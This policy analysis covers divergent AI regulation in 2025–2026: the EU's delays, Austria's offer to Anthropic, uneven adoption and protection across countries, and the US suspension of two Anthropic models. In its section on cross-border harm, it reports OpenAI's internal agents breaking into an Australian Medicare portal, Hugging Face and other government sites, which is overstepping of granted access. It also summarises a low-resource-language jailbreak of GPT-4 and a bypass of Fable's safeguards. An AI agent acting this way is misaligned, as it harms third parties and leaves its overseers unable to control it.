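In September 2025, Apple (2025) asked the EU to repeal the DMA or, failing that, to move enforcement from the Commission to an independent agency. Nine months later, it withheld a product that many iPhone owners wanted and publicly blamed the same law. The company may sincerely believe that the duty is dangerous, but the delay also puts pressure on the Commission. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the dispute with the Commission's Henna Virkkunen in a video call three weeks after the announcement.

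Markeviciute (2026) argues in a commentary published with Euronews that a growing number of technology companies delay or withhold features in the EU. That may be true, but news reports are a poor way to count these cases because they cover missing features far more often than products that arrive in Europe on time. A reliable count would start from a list of all major AI launches and record when each reached the EU, Britain and the United States.

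### Threats to leave and actual moves

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days. Lawmakers later adopted duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI stayed in the market and signed the Code of Practice. The episode is a reason to discount such threats, though the final duties may have been lighter than the ones Altman feared.

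A few AI companies have moved to another country. The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Press reports linked the move to US limits on investment in Chinese AI and on chip exports. This case is some evidence that legal restrictions can lead an AI company to relocate, but it isn't evidence that safety standards have the same effect.

Lancieri and colleagues suggested that the US order of January 2025, which withdrew earlier safety measures, might encourage companies to move operations to the United States, but they named no company that had done so. Lawyers quoted in an article on Mondaq also treat relocation as a future possibility. They report that many international businesses instead follow a fairly strict common standard and adjust it for each country.

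Delaying a feature is much cheaper than moving staff to another country. Apple can hold back Siri AI in Europe and still sell iPhones there, so it risks only the sales that depend on that feature. It can also end the delay with a software update, whereas a company that has moved cannot easily return.

Lobbying is the most common response in the public record, followed by delayed launches. Companies less often withhold a product without giving a release date, though some of these products may turn out to have been only delayed. Apple, for example, calls Siri AI "delayed" but gives no timeline. Relocation in response to AI safety rules is the rarest, and no leading laboratory is publicly known to have done it.

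This ranking partly reflects what outsiders can see. Companies publish their consultation responses, and customers notice a missing feature. A developer that sends one training run abroad, or a founder who registers a new company in another country from the start, may leave no public record of why.

### The EU's postponement and Britain's missing bill

The EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The July amendments moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had presented the changes as part of a drive to make European business more competitive, so the postponement looks like a step in a race to the bottom.

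But several details fit the EU's official explanation that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The EU kept its duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to the leading laboratories, and began enforcing them on schedule. The same amendments added a prohibited practice and strengthened the AI Office. Observer reports that they also gave member states another year, until August 2027, to set up regulatory sandboxes. Companies benefit from sandboxes, so this delay is hard to explain as an attempt to attract business.

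The EU probably had mixed motives for its delay. Missing standards gave it a reason to wait, and worries about competitiveness may have made a long delay more acceptable. Colorado has also rewritten its AI law, so the EU is not alone in struggling with broad rules on high-risk uses. It is unclear from this how long the EU would have waited without foreign competition.

US pressure could also influence whether the EU keeps to its new dates. In September the US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, said his country would not let others regulate American companies so heavily that they could not get ahead of China, according to CaleaEuropeana.ro's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. His speech came too late to affect the July amendments.

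Britain has never had an AI statute, and ministers have not passed the bill that people in the industry have expected since the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. The government has instead proposed the AI Growth Lab, a sandbox that would give companies temporary exemptions from existing rules. Abiri reports that ministers feared scaring off investors, which suggests that competition contributed to the bill's delay. But Britain also tends to regulate through existing authorities, which could help explain the delay. Because no law took effect, researchers can't compare investment before and after it.

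DeepMind, a leading laboratory now part of Google, started in London in 2010, long before governments considered laws on frontier models, so its presence there is not evidence that the lack of a bill attracts companies. In July its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US standards body to which laboratories would submit frontier models before release, voluntarily at first. He said the improvised US restrictions on Anthropic's models had convinced him that Washington needed a permanent structure. He was evidently not satisfied with having light rules at home, at least for the American market.

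### Austria's offer to Anthropic

Austria tried to attract a developer by promising stable rules. After the US export order of June 2026, Anthropic could not sort users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it cut off its European customers' access to Mythos and Fable. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, then wrote to Virkkunen proposing that the EU explore the "strategic establishment and participation" of Anthropic in Europe. According to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026), he wanted to offer the company legal certainty, market access and capital.

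Pröll did not say whether he meant a subsidiary, an equity stake or something looser. In the letter, quoted in The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe*, he argued that a company that puts safety before speed would be "set free" in Europe. The offer was the opposite of a race to the bottom, since Austria was competing on predictability and did not propose to relax the AI Act for Anthropic.

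There is no sign that the offer worked. Anthropic did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to The Telegraph India's *Austria calls on European Union to host Anthropic*. Its representative later told members of the European Parliament that the company would continue to work with the US government on a predictable framework for customers abroad, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Decoder called the plan unrealistic, citing Anthropic's patriotism and the risk of retaliation by the Trump administration. The United States soon lifted its restrictions, which removed the most urgent reason to look elsewhere.

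Even a company that wanted to move would have trouble escaping US power. To move to Europe, Anthropic would have to transfer its models there, and the US government could probably apply export controls to the transfer too. *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* (Toma, 2026) adds that the company would still depend on American chips and cloud services. It estimates that the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's frontier AI compute, and that large American companies supply around 70% of Europe's cloud market.

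Austria's letter therefore shows that at least one government sees legal stability as an advantage, but it does not show that stability attracts laboratories. The EU was also about to change the dates of its own law, which made a promise of stability from an EU member somewhat awkward. Observer's claim that companies value predictability may still be right. Better evidence would be a laboratory choosing a strict but stable jurisdiction over a lax and unpredictable one with similar electricity, chips and staff.

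### Measured effects on investment and location

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have isolated the effect of AI-specific rules on investment, where start-ups locate or which products are available. This is partly because the EU's main duties have not started or have only recently become enforceable. Researchers could study how companies respond to a law before it takes effect, but postponements make it hard to know which date companies expected.

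A single large entry can also easily distort the available investment figures. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds that IT infrastructure received 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but one entry in the data accounts for most of that. The share falls to about 28% when only the EU's 27 member states are counted. Worldwide, very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment. In the invented example, one deal worth 2 billion in the countries without a strict law would create the whole apparent effect.

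Hiring data have a similar weakness. In the same study, the median of an AI hiring index across 27 countries rose from −4.32 in 2023 to 6.80 in 2024. Comparing only those two years could make almost any law passed in between appear to have increased hiring. Much of the rise was a recovery, since the index had been positive from 2018 to 2020. More venture capital in one year was associated with more hiring in the next, but only when the analysis controlled for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected them all in the same year. A fall in investment would therefore not reliably predict what happens to AI jobs.

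*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests another way to estimate a law's effect on foreign investment, called a synthetic control. Researchers take a weighted average of several countries without the law, choosing the weights so that it matches the regulated country's past investment. They then use this average to estimate what investment would have been without the law. This would be difficult for the EU because few economies resemble it, and those that do, such as Britain, sell so much to the EU that its rules affect their companies too.

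The postponement may give researchers a better opportunity to measure whether the law affects how many products Europeans can buy. For eight months from December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to uses such as hiring software but not yet to AI in regulated products. Researchers could compare launches in the two groups, inside and outside the EU. They would have to allow for companies rushing to sell systems before the deadline, since systems sold by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. Because of that rush, launches of hiring software might rise just before December 2027 and fall just after, even if the law had no lasting effect.

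## Unequal protection between countries and between institutions

People can have weak protection from AI even when no company has exploited a difference between laws. Some governments cannot enforce their own rules, and some hospitals cannot test the software they buy.

### Four gaps that can come apart

Countries differ in their residents' access to AI, their written rules, their ability to enforce those rules, and the protection people actually get.

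American companies build most of the leading AI models, and about a third of working-age Americans use AI, but Congress has passed no general AI statute. The EU's AI Act is law in all 27 member states, yet the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because national authorities were slow to prepare. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has published research on more than 30 frontier systems, according to Zeng and colleagues, but no AI statute allows the British government to hold back a model that does badly.

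Even a country with laws and institutions can leave people unprotected. Albayaydh and Flechais (2026) illustrate this in *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* with a household in Amman. Jordan has a data protection law and a national cybersecurity strategy, but a domestic worker in the household may not know that the living-room camera streams to a phone she has never seen. If she wanted to object, she could not name an authority that would hear her complaint.

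People can also be better protected than their local rules would suggest, for example when Brazilians use a model that its developer tested to satisfy EU rules.

### How many people use AI

The latest figures covering most of the world come from Microsoft. In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI, according to Heute's *KI-Boom hält an, Österreich liegt weit über dem Schnitt*. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3% and Ireland with 49.9%. The United States came 21st with 33.0%, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Microsoft also compares the "Global North", in which it includes Singapore and the Emirates, with the "Global South".

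| Share of people aged 15–64 using generative AI | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Difference, North minus South (percentage points) | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |

The gap is widening in percentage points, although use grew at similar rates over the period in the table, by about 17% in the North and 15% in the South. At equal growth rates, the group with the higher share gains more percentage points each quarter, so the gap will keep widening until use in the North levels off.

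AI adoption also varies widely within the South. South Africa's rate reached 23.1% in the first quarter, well above the world average, and the country ranked 46th of 147 economies, according to IT-Online's *SA holds its own as global AI adoption accelerates* (2026). Microsoft attributes the overall gap between North and South to shortages of electricity, internet connections and digital skills, and to AI tools that work poorly in local languages.

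These figures are estimates by Microsoft, which sells AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company starts with anonymised data from its own products and adjusts them for device access and phone use. According to The Straits Times' *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says*, the data come mainly from Windows computers and services such as Bing and Copilot, cover Apple devices only partly, and are incomplete for Russia, Iran and China. Official Chinese statistics have put AI use in China far above Microsoft's estimate of 16.4%. Microsoft's estimates are probably also less reliable where most people go online by phone, as in much of Africa.

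Forsal's *AI dodatkowo pogłębia podział świata na bogatą północ i ubogie południe?* points out that the figures count someone who opened one of 19 AI tools once the same as someone who uses one all day. They therefore measure how many people have tried AI, and show little about how much a country's hospitals, courts or banks depend on it.

### What 24 governments have in place

Zeng and colleagues' November 2026 assessment is the most detailed recent comparison of what governments can do about frontier AI. It covers six dimensions, divided into 22 indicators and 130 yes-or-no questions. For each indicator, the researchers placed each country in one of five tiers: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. They describe S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

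| Dimension | Ratings in tier S or A | Most common arrangement | Rarest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16 of 24 countries) | Dedicated bodies, funding and oversight of the government's own AI use (7) |
| Risk monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Identifying new risks (16) | Registering AI systems and auditing what they do (6) |
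| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency reports (10) | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Controls on deployment (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Responsibility for AI agents (about a third of countries) | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

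The 51% for institutions is the share of ratings that were S or A. That dimension has four indicators, so the 24 countries received 96 ratings, of which about 49 were S or A. Across the table, most governments can write a standard or send a delegate to a meeting, but only 6 of the 24 have stable arrangements for learning about AI incidents.

Tier A can be fairly easy to reach. On laws and policies, a country qualifies if it has a bill before parliament and its data-protection authority has opened one investigation into an AI product. On red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), published results from domestic institutions count, which can include companies' reports on their own models. A country with strong developers could therefore do well on that indicator without any government testers.

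The sample includes 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). High-income countries were much better prepared overall than the other two groups, which were close to each other, although the poorest group was weaker in technical testing and accountability. Because that group is so small, a change in one country could shift its results considerably. Egypt, Ethiopia and South Africa are the only African countries in the sample, too few to represent the continent.

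Zeng and colleagues used only public information available by 31 August 2026. They recorded "no" when they found no evidence, though they acknowledge that an arrangement may exist without a public record. This approach favours governments that publish a lot. The researchers looked for records of enforcement or exercises rather than accepting a rule as proof of implementation. They calculated no overall scores and warn against reading the results as a ranking. France, Germany and Italy each get credit for directly applicable EU regulations, so some of their ratings reflect one shared law.

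Other indexes would give different results. A comparison of seven leading measures of AI readiness, which Albayaydh and Flechais cite, found average correlations of only 33–47%, partly because national scores hide differences between cities and villages, men and women, and rich and poor.

### Why national institutions may not reach households

Albayaydh and Flechais draw on their experience assessing countries' cybersecurity and on earlier fieldwork in Jordanian homes. National assessments rely heavily on officials and other experts, who know which laws and agencies exist. A public awareness campaign can therefore improve a country's rating even if nobody has measured how many people it reached or whether they understood it.

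They find several reasons why protection fails to reach people at home. Residents may not understand the rules or the device, the person who controls the device may have power over the others, and there may be no complaints procedure that an ordinary person can use. Poor infrastructure and high costs add to these problems. They cite a study from China in which researchers interviewed 26 migrant domestic workers and five agency staff about surveillance in smart homes. The workers could not in practice use the data protection law that covered them, and the law reinforced their employers' power.

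This evidence mostly concerns cameras and voice assistants, so it does not show how often people lack protection from AI more generally. But it shows why counting laws and agencies can overstate protection. The problem isn't confined to poorer countries, since studies of smart homes repeatedly find that bystanders know less about a device and have less control over it than its owner does.

### Risks in Africa that standard tests can miss

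Safety tests written in rich countries may miss risks in Africa because the people who write them choose which harms to look for, which languages to use and what setting to assume.

Some harms depend on local politics. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) describes how altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 elections. A test for English slurs would probably miss a message that sounds harmless to outsiders but threatening to a particular community. But a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon measures much the same danger in Nairobi as in London.

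A model may refuse a harmful request in one language but answer it in another. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful English requests into languages with little training data. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English but to about 53% in Zulu. An attacker who could try four such languages would get a harmful answer to 79% of the requests. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models may do much better, but testing it only in English would have missed this weakness.

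Albayaydh and Flechais argue that makers of smart-home devices implicitly assume some outside protection, such as a law the manufacturer must obey or an authority that bystanders can turn to. A product that seemed safe enough in its home country may be dangerous where that protection is missing in practice.

African governments could commission tests for these risks, but most have other priorities. Iluobe and Selvan read 13 national AI strategies, the African Union's strategy, and 35 speeches and other public statements from the Union and ten African governments. All 13 national strategies strongly emphasized economic development. The researchers rated six of them low on attention to safety and only two, Nigeria's and Morocco's, high. Where the strategies and statements discussed safety, they mostly covered disinformation, privacy, bias and jobs, with little on dependence on foreign technology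 or the risks of more capable AI.

A government's strategy can also differ from what its leaders emphasise. Ethiopia's strategy was rated medium-to-high on safety, but its public statements were rated low. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI". The ratings are the researchers' judgements and exclude some statements because of translation problems. They measure what governments say, and Iluobe and Selvan think governments probably lack the capacity to carry out even the safety promises they have made.

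### Hospitals and banks

Institutions within one country can differ as much as countries do. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, 2025) draws on a 2023 national survey answered by 2,425 hospitals. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, for example to estimate which patients were likely to deteriorate. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested them for bias.

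Hospitals were more likely to run such tests if they built their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Most hospitals got models from the company that supplied their electronic records. The US federal office for health information technology reported that the share of hospitals using predictive AI rose to 71% in the 2024 round, with small, rural and independent hospitals still behind.

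Small hospitals have a statistical problem as well as a financial one, because they treat too few patients to check a supplier's claims reliably. Suppose a supplier claims that its model misses 5% of patients with a dangerous infection, but at one hospital it misses 10%. If the hospital has 40 such patients a year, it should expect two misses under the supplier's claim but four at the true rate. Even if the claim were true, four or more misses would occur by chance in about one year in seven, so four misses would be only weak evidence against it. A hospital group with 2,000 such patients would expect 100 misses and find about 200, which chance could not plausibly explain. To detect the same fault, the small hospital would need many years of data or results from other hospitals with similar patients.

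Banks have more money for testing, but they also depend on suppliers. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75% used AI. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, and 46% said they partly understood it. A third of AI uses came from outside suppliers, and firms generally understood those systems less well than their own.

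### Differences between AI companies

An institution that cannot test a model has to rely on its developer, and developers' safety practices vary widely. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) compared these practices as of July 2025. Meta had published a safety framework but released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against it, which the framework did not require. Mistral had published only a framework for moderating user inputs, and no tests of dangerous capabilities. One company could therefore freely publish a model that another would have considered too dangerous to release openly.

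This comparison is more than a year old. Mistral had reportedly committed to the EU's Code of Practice by then, and the Commission can now enforce the duties behind the code, so the differences may have narrowed for the largest models sold in Europe. Outsiders still find it hard to check whether a company follows its own framework.

Institutions with little money have good reasons to choose open-weight models, which they can download and adapt. But Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often fail to detect the change. A health ministry that adapts an open model to a local language could make it less safe while making it more useful, and might not have the staff to notice.

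### What slow adopters can gain by waiting

Slow adoption can protect people. If a clinic buys its first diagnostic system in 2029, other hospitals may already have found the product's worst faults, and the supplier may have corrected them. The clinic's government can also see which rules worked in other countries before writing its own.

This advantage is greatest for faults that appear everywhere, such as a security hole in widely used software. It is much smaller for faults that depend on local languages, diseases or politics, because the first users may never encounter them. Late adopters also have to hear about a fault to benefit. The assessment by Zeng and colleagues found that only 7 of 24 countries had stable arrangements for cross-border warnings and joint exercises, so much of what one country learns may never reach others.

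A government can wait for better products before buying AI for its hospitals, but waiting does little to limit its citizens' exposure to AI elsewhere. Millions of people in poorer countries already use chatbots, and criminals can send them AI-generated fraud from abroad.

Some people go further and treat AI safety as a luxury that poor countries can leave until later. Governments short of doctors, teachers and electricity have good reason to spend scarce money on those first. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this argument but object that disinformation, misuse of surveillance and job losses are already happening in Africa, while dependence on foreign technology is growing. They add that large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent, so giving safety a low priority may not be entirely a government's own choice. Their first objection is stronger because it holds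 even for a government that sets its priorities without outside influence.

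## The disorder a patchwork could cause

Differences between rules are often just an inconvenience, as when a company pays two sets of lawyers or iPhone owners in Europe wait for Siri AI. Disorder, which is more serious, means that the arrangements people rely on to prevent, notice and repair harm stop working. The people who know about a danger may not be the ones with a duty to act on it, or a service may disappear without notice.

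The best evidence so far comes from two events in June 2026. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the US government cut off access to two Anthropic models. Neither event was a catastrophe, and differences between national rules explain only part of each.

### Harm that starts under one regime and lands in another

The law where a developer works determines how carefully the developer must contain its AI agents during tests. If that law requires little containment, an agent may do damage in another country whose rules did not apply to the test and whose government has little power over the developer.

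Early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was working on a research task about medical spending. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. From the Medicare portal, it retrieved public and non-public material, including parts of internal program files and settings. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament in November.

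OpenAI told the agency that runs Medicare that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords. The company has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Harm of this kind has therefore already happened, although the known damage was modest. It is still only a forecast that an agent will expose patients' records or disable a hospital in a country that had no say over how the developer tested the agent.

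Uniform rules would have prevented the Medicare breach only if they had covered internal testing. If Australia and the United States had both copied California's S.B. 53, OpenAI would not have had to report the breach, let alone prevent it, because nobody was injured. The EU's duties might not have applied either, because the model was unreleased. A shared rule that required developers to isolate their internal agents, and had inspectors check, would have had a better chance of preventing the breach.

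The July breach at Hugging Face is an even weaker argument for uniformity, because both companies are American. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The problem was how OpenAI contained and monitored its agents, and identical laws would not have solved it if they all left that gap.

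Some Australian security agencies want more influence over AI developers, and have called on the government to let companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models in Australia. Both companies have told a parliamentary inquiry that Australia would need to change its copyright law to encourage this. A government that wants more power over AI safety may therefore come under pressure to relax its rules in another field.

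### Warnings that stop at borders

After an incident abroad, the developer is often the only one who knows what happened. It has to find the incident in its records, decide whom to tell and reach someone who can act. A delay at any of these steps leaves the weakness unfixed for longer. If no law requires the developer to warn foreign victims, whether they are warned depends on its goodwill.

In the Medicare case, the information took about three months to reach the Australian prime minister's office.

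| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team documented it | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days |

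OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review earlier tests. It then emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am, and the agency's staff first looked at it about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

In July, the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh said of the Hugging Face attack that Australians were "relying on the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening" (SBS News, *'Literally terrifying'*). The Medicare breach had happened weeks earlier, but nobody in Canberra knew about it yet.

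Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began with an apology when a parliamentary committee questioned the company in Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI had waited to warn people because it wanted to understand the facts better, and had since learned that it should do so even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports his explanation that the company had not gone straight to ministers because its staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

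A common duty to notify victims within 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the second stage from at least 29 days to three. The prime minister's office would still have waited about 66 days. The duty would not have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner, and the last nine days depended mostly on how Australian agencies communicate with each other.

If a reporting deadline runs from discovery, a developer can also benefit from not looking for breaches. OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on its review in October, using about 7,000 specialised chips to search some 50 petabytes of data. A competitor that skipped such a review would save the money and have less to report. A reporting duty therefore works better alongside a duty to monitor agents during tests. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors them in real time, and that this had allowed it to warn New South Wales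 about another breach within 48 hours.

Warnings were also late outside Australia. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did something their users had not intended. It discussed one of these, which it called the "wiki incident", only after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome.

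The more dangerous version of this mechanism has not been documented. Suppose ten countries use the same software for their health statistics, and an agent finds a weakness in one country's system. The agent's developer warns that country, which repairs its own system without telling the others. Criminals could then use the same weakness in the other nine. A law that requires developers to notify only the direct victim would not prevent this.

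### Sudden loss of a model that others depend on

A company may build a new model into its products because older ones cannot do the same work. If the company has no alternative, an order from the developer's government to restrict access to the model can halt that work, even though the company has broken no rule. The order may also cut off people the government never meant to exclude, because the developer cannot tell its users apart.

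Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included the company's own foreign employees.

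Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its older models stayed available.

Press accounts differ on the dates, but according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved access to Mythos for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable users worldwide regained access on 1 July, after 19 days. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other Mythos partners in the US and abroad, so some foreign organisations that used Mythos for defence had to wait longer than their American counterparts.

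Sources disagree about how much damage this did. In *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026), the Dutch technology news site IO+ expected little immediate economic harm because companies had barely begun to use the models. Two weeks later, its *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) claimed that the suspension had severely disrupted European science and that many institutions had built the models into their research. The earlier judgement is more convincing, since the public had been able to use Fable for only three days. A similar order against a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for a year could do far more harm, but that has not happened.

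Some customers may not know that they depend on a particular model. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that business software may automatically switch to a developer's latest model. A company could therefore lose a service without having chosen the model behind it. The article calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

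Uniform safety rules would probably not have prevented the suspension, because Washington could still have used its export powers even if the United States and the EU had identical AI laws. The European Commission responded that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. A binding agreement between allies to give notice, or to treat each other's users equally, would have addressed the problem more directly than a common list of safety tests.

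European researchers disagreed about how to reduce the dependence. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for joint investment in European models and chips, comparable to the creation of Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete with models like Fable, and proposed securing access through contracts, data centre investments and credible trade threats. Contracts can be signed faster than an industry can be built, but they might not protect customers if the developer's government blocks the supply.

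In its July action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the European Commission acknowledges that developers outside the EU build most frontier capabilities and that access to them often depends on opaque processes, according to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026). The EU can set conditions for selling a model in its market, but it cannot make another government allow the sale.

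### Legal duties that conflict

Many rules differ without conflicting. If one country requires a safety test every year and another every two years, a developer can test yearly and satisfy both. Two laws conflict when obeying one means breaking the other. The company then has to choose which law to break, leave one of the markets or split its service in two. People lose the service if the company leaves their country, and they may get a version that fewer experts maintain if it splits the service.

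The June export order shows how such a conflict could develop. To exclude only foreign nationals, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's citizenship. It avoided this problem by cutting everyone off. A company that started collecting passport details in case of another order would have to justify this under EU data protection law, which limits companies to the personal data they need.

In a sharper conflict, a developer could be unable to obey two countries' rules at once. Suppose an AI agent finds a weakness in software that several governments use. The developer's own government orders the developer to keep the weakness secret until domestic agencies have repaired their systems, while Australian law requires it to warn affected agencies within three days. No such case involving AI is publicly known.

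For now, the better documented disputes concern data protection. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), an essay by the law student Aryan Sharma, cites a €290 million fine that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber for sending European drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards. Uber could have used approved safeguards without breaking US law, so the two countries' rules did not truly conflict, although the safeguards were costly to provide.

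Rules that are costly to follow can weaken security. If a company fears fines for moving data across borders, it may set up separate systems in each region. It then has more places to defend against attackers, and its security staff have a less complete view of its systems. Smaller companies that cannot afford several systems may leave some markets to larger competitors. Sharma argues that mid-sized companies already face this choice but gives no figures for how many have withdrawn.

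Uniform rules would help most with this mechanism, because identical laws cannot contradict each other. Governments could also remove a conflict without agreeing on everything. In the secret weakness example, they would need only a common rule on when a duty to warn overrides an order to stay silent.

### Hurried overreaction after an accident

After an accident, a government has to decide what to do before investigators have established the cause. Writing a new law takes months, so the government uses existing powers, even if lawmakers designed them for something else. These powers may be too broad to affect only the dangerous system. Other governments then respond to the disruption as well as to the accident, and a temporary measure can become the model for permanent rules.

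The US order in June followed an alarming report rather than an accident. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could use one. The government acted three days after the model's release. The consequences soon reached other companies. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI first offered its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to partners that the administration had approved.

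Anthropic considered the order an overreaction. It tested several less capable models, including competitors', and reported that they could find the same weaknesses. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it said governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

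Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and outsiders cannot check the government's reasoning because its letter did not explain the danger in detail. Briefly pausing a three-day-old product also does fairly little harm compared with a possible wave of cyberattacks. During the suspension, Anthropic built a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

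A patchwork can make overreaction more likely even if every government acts rationally, because each has reason to ignore costs that fall abroad. In a hypothetical case, suspending a model for a month prevents expected harm worth 150 million, all of it in the developer's country. The suspension costs users in that country 100 million and users elsewhere 200 million. The developer's government would count a net gain of 50 million, although the world as a whole would lose 150 million. A common safety standard would not change this calculation unless it also made governments consider users abroad.

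A shared way to measure danger might help governments respond in proportion. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for flaws that let users bypass a model's safeguards. The draft scale rates each flaw by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort an attacker needs and how easily others could discover it. If officials had agreed on such a scale before June, they would at least have had a common basis for arguing about the Amazon report. But governments would have good reason to want independent experts to do the scoring, since the companies would otherwise be judging their own products.

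Australia's response to the Medicare breach is evidence that alarm does not always lead to hasty rules. The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review by its agencies and is considering AI safety legislation for 2027. It had less reason to hurry than Washington did, because the breach was three months old when ministers heard about it and no patient records seemed to be involved. A government might act more hastily after a worse accident. The US order has also not set off a cycle of retaliation so far. The EU responded mainly with criticism and plans for greater independence.

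### The case for different rules

Uniform rules would have only partly helped with the events of 2026, and they have disadvantages. Governments do not yet know which AI rules work. If they try different ones, researchers can compare the results, which they could not do under a single worldwide rule. For example, one country could require developers to report every unauthorised intrusion by an agent, and another only those that cause serious damage. After two years, officials could see which system revealed more dangers and how many trivial reports staff had to read under each.

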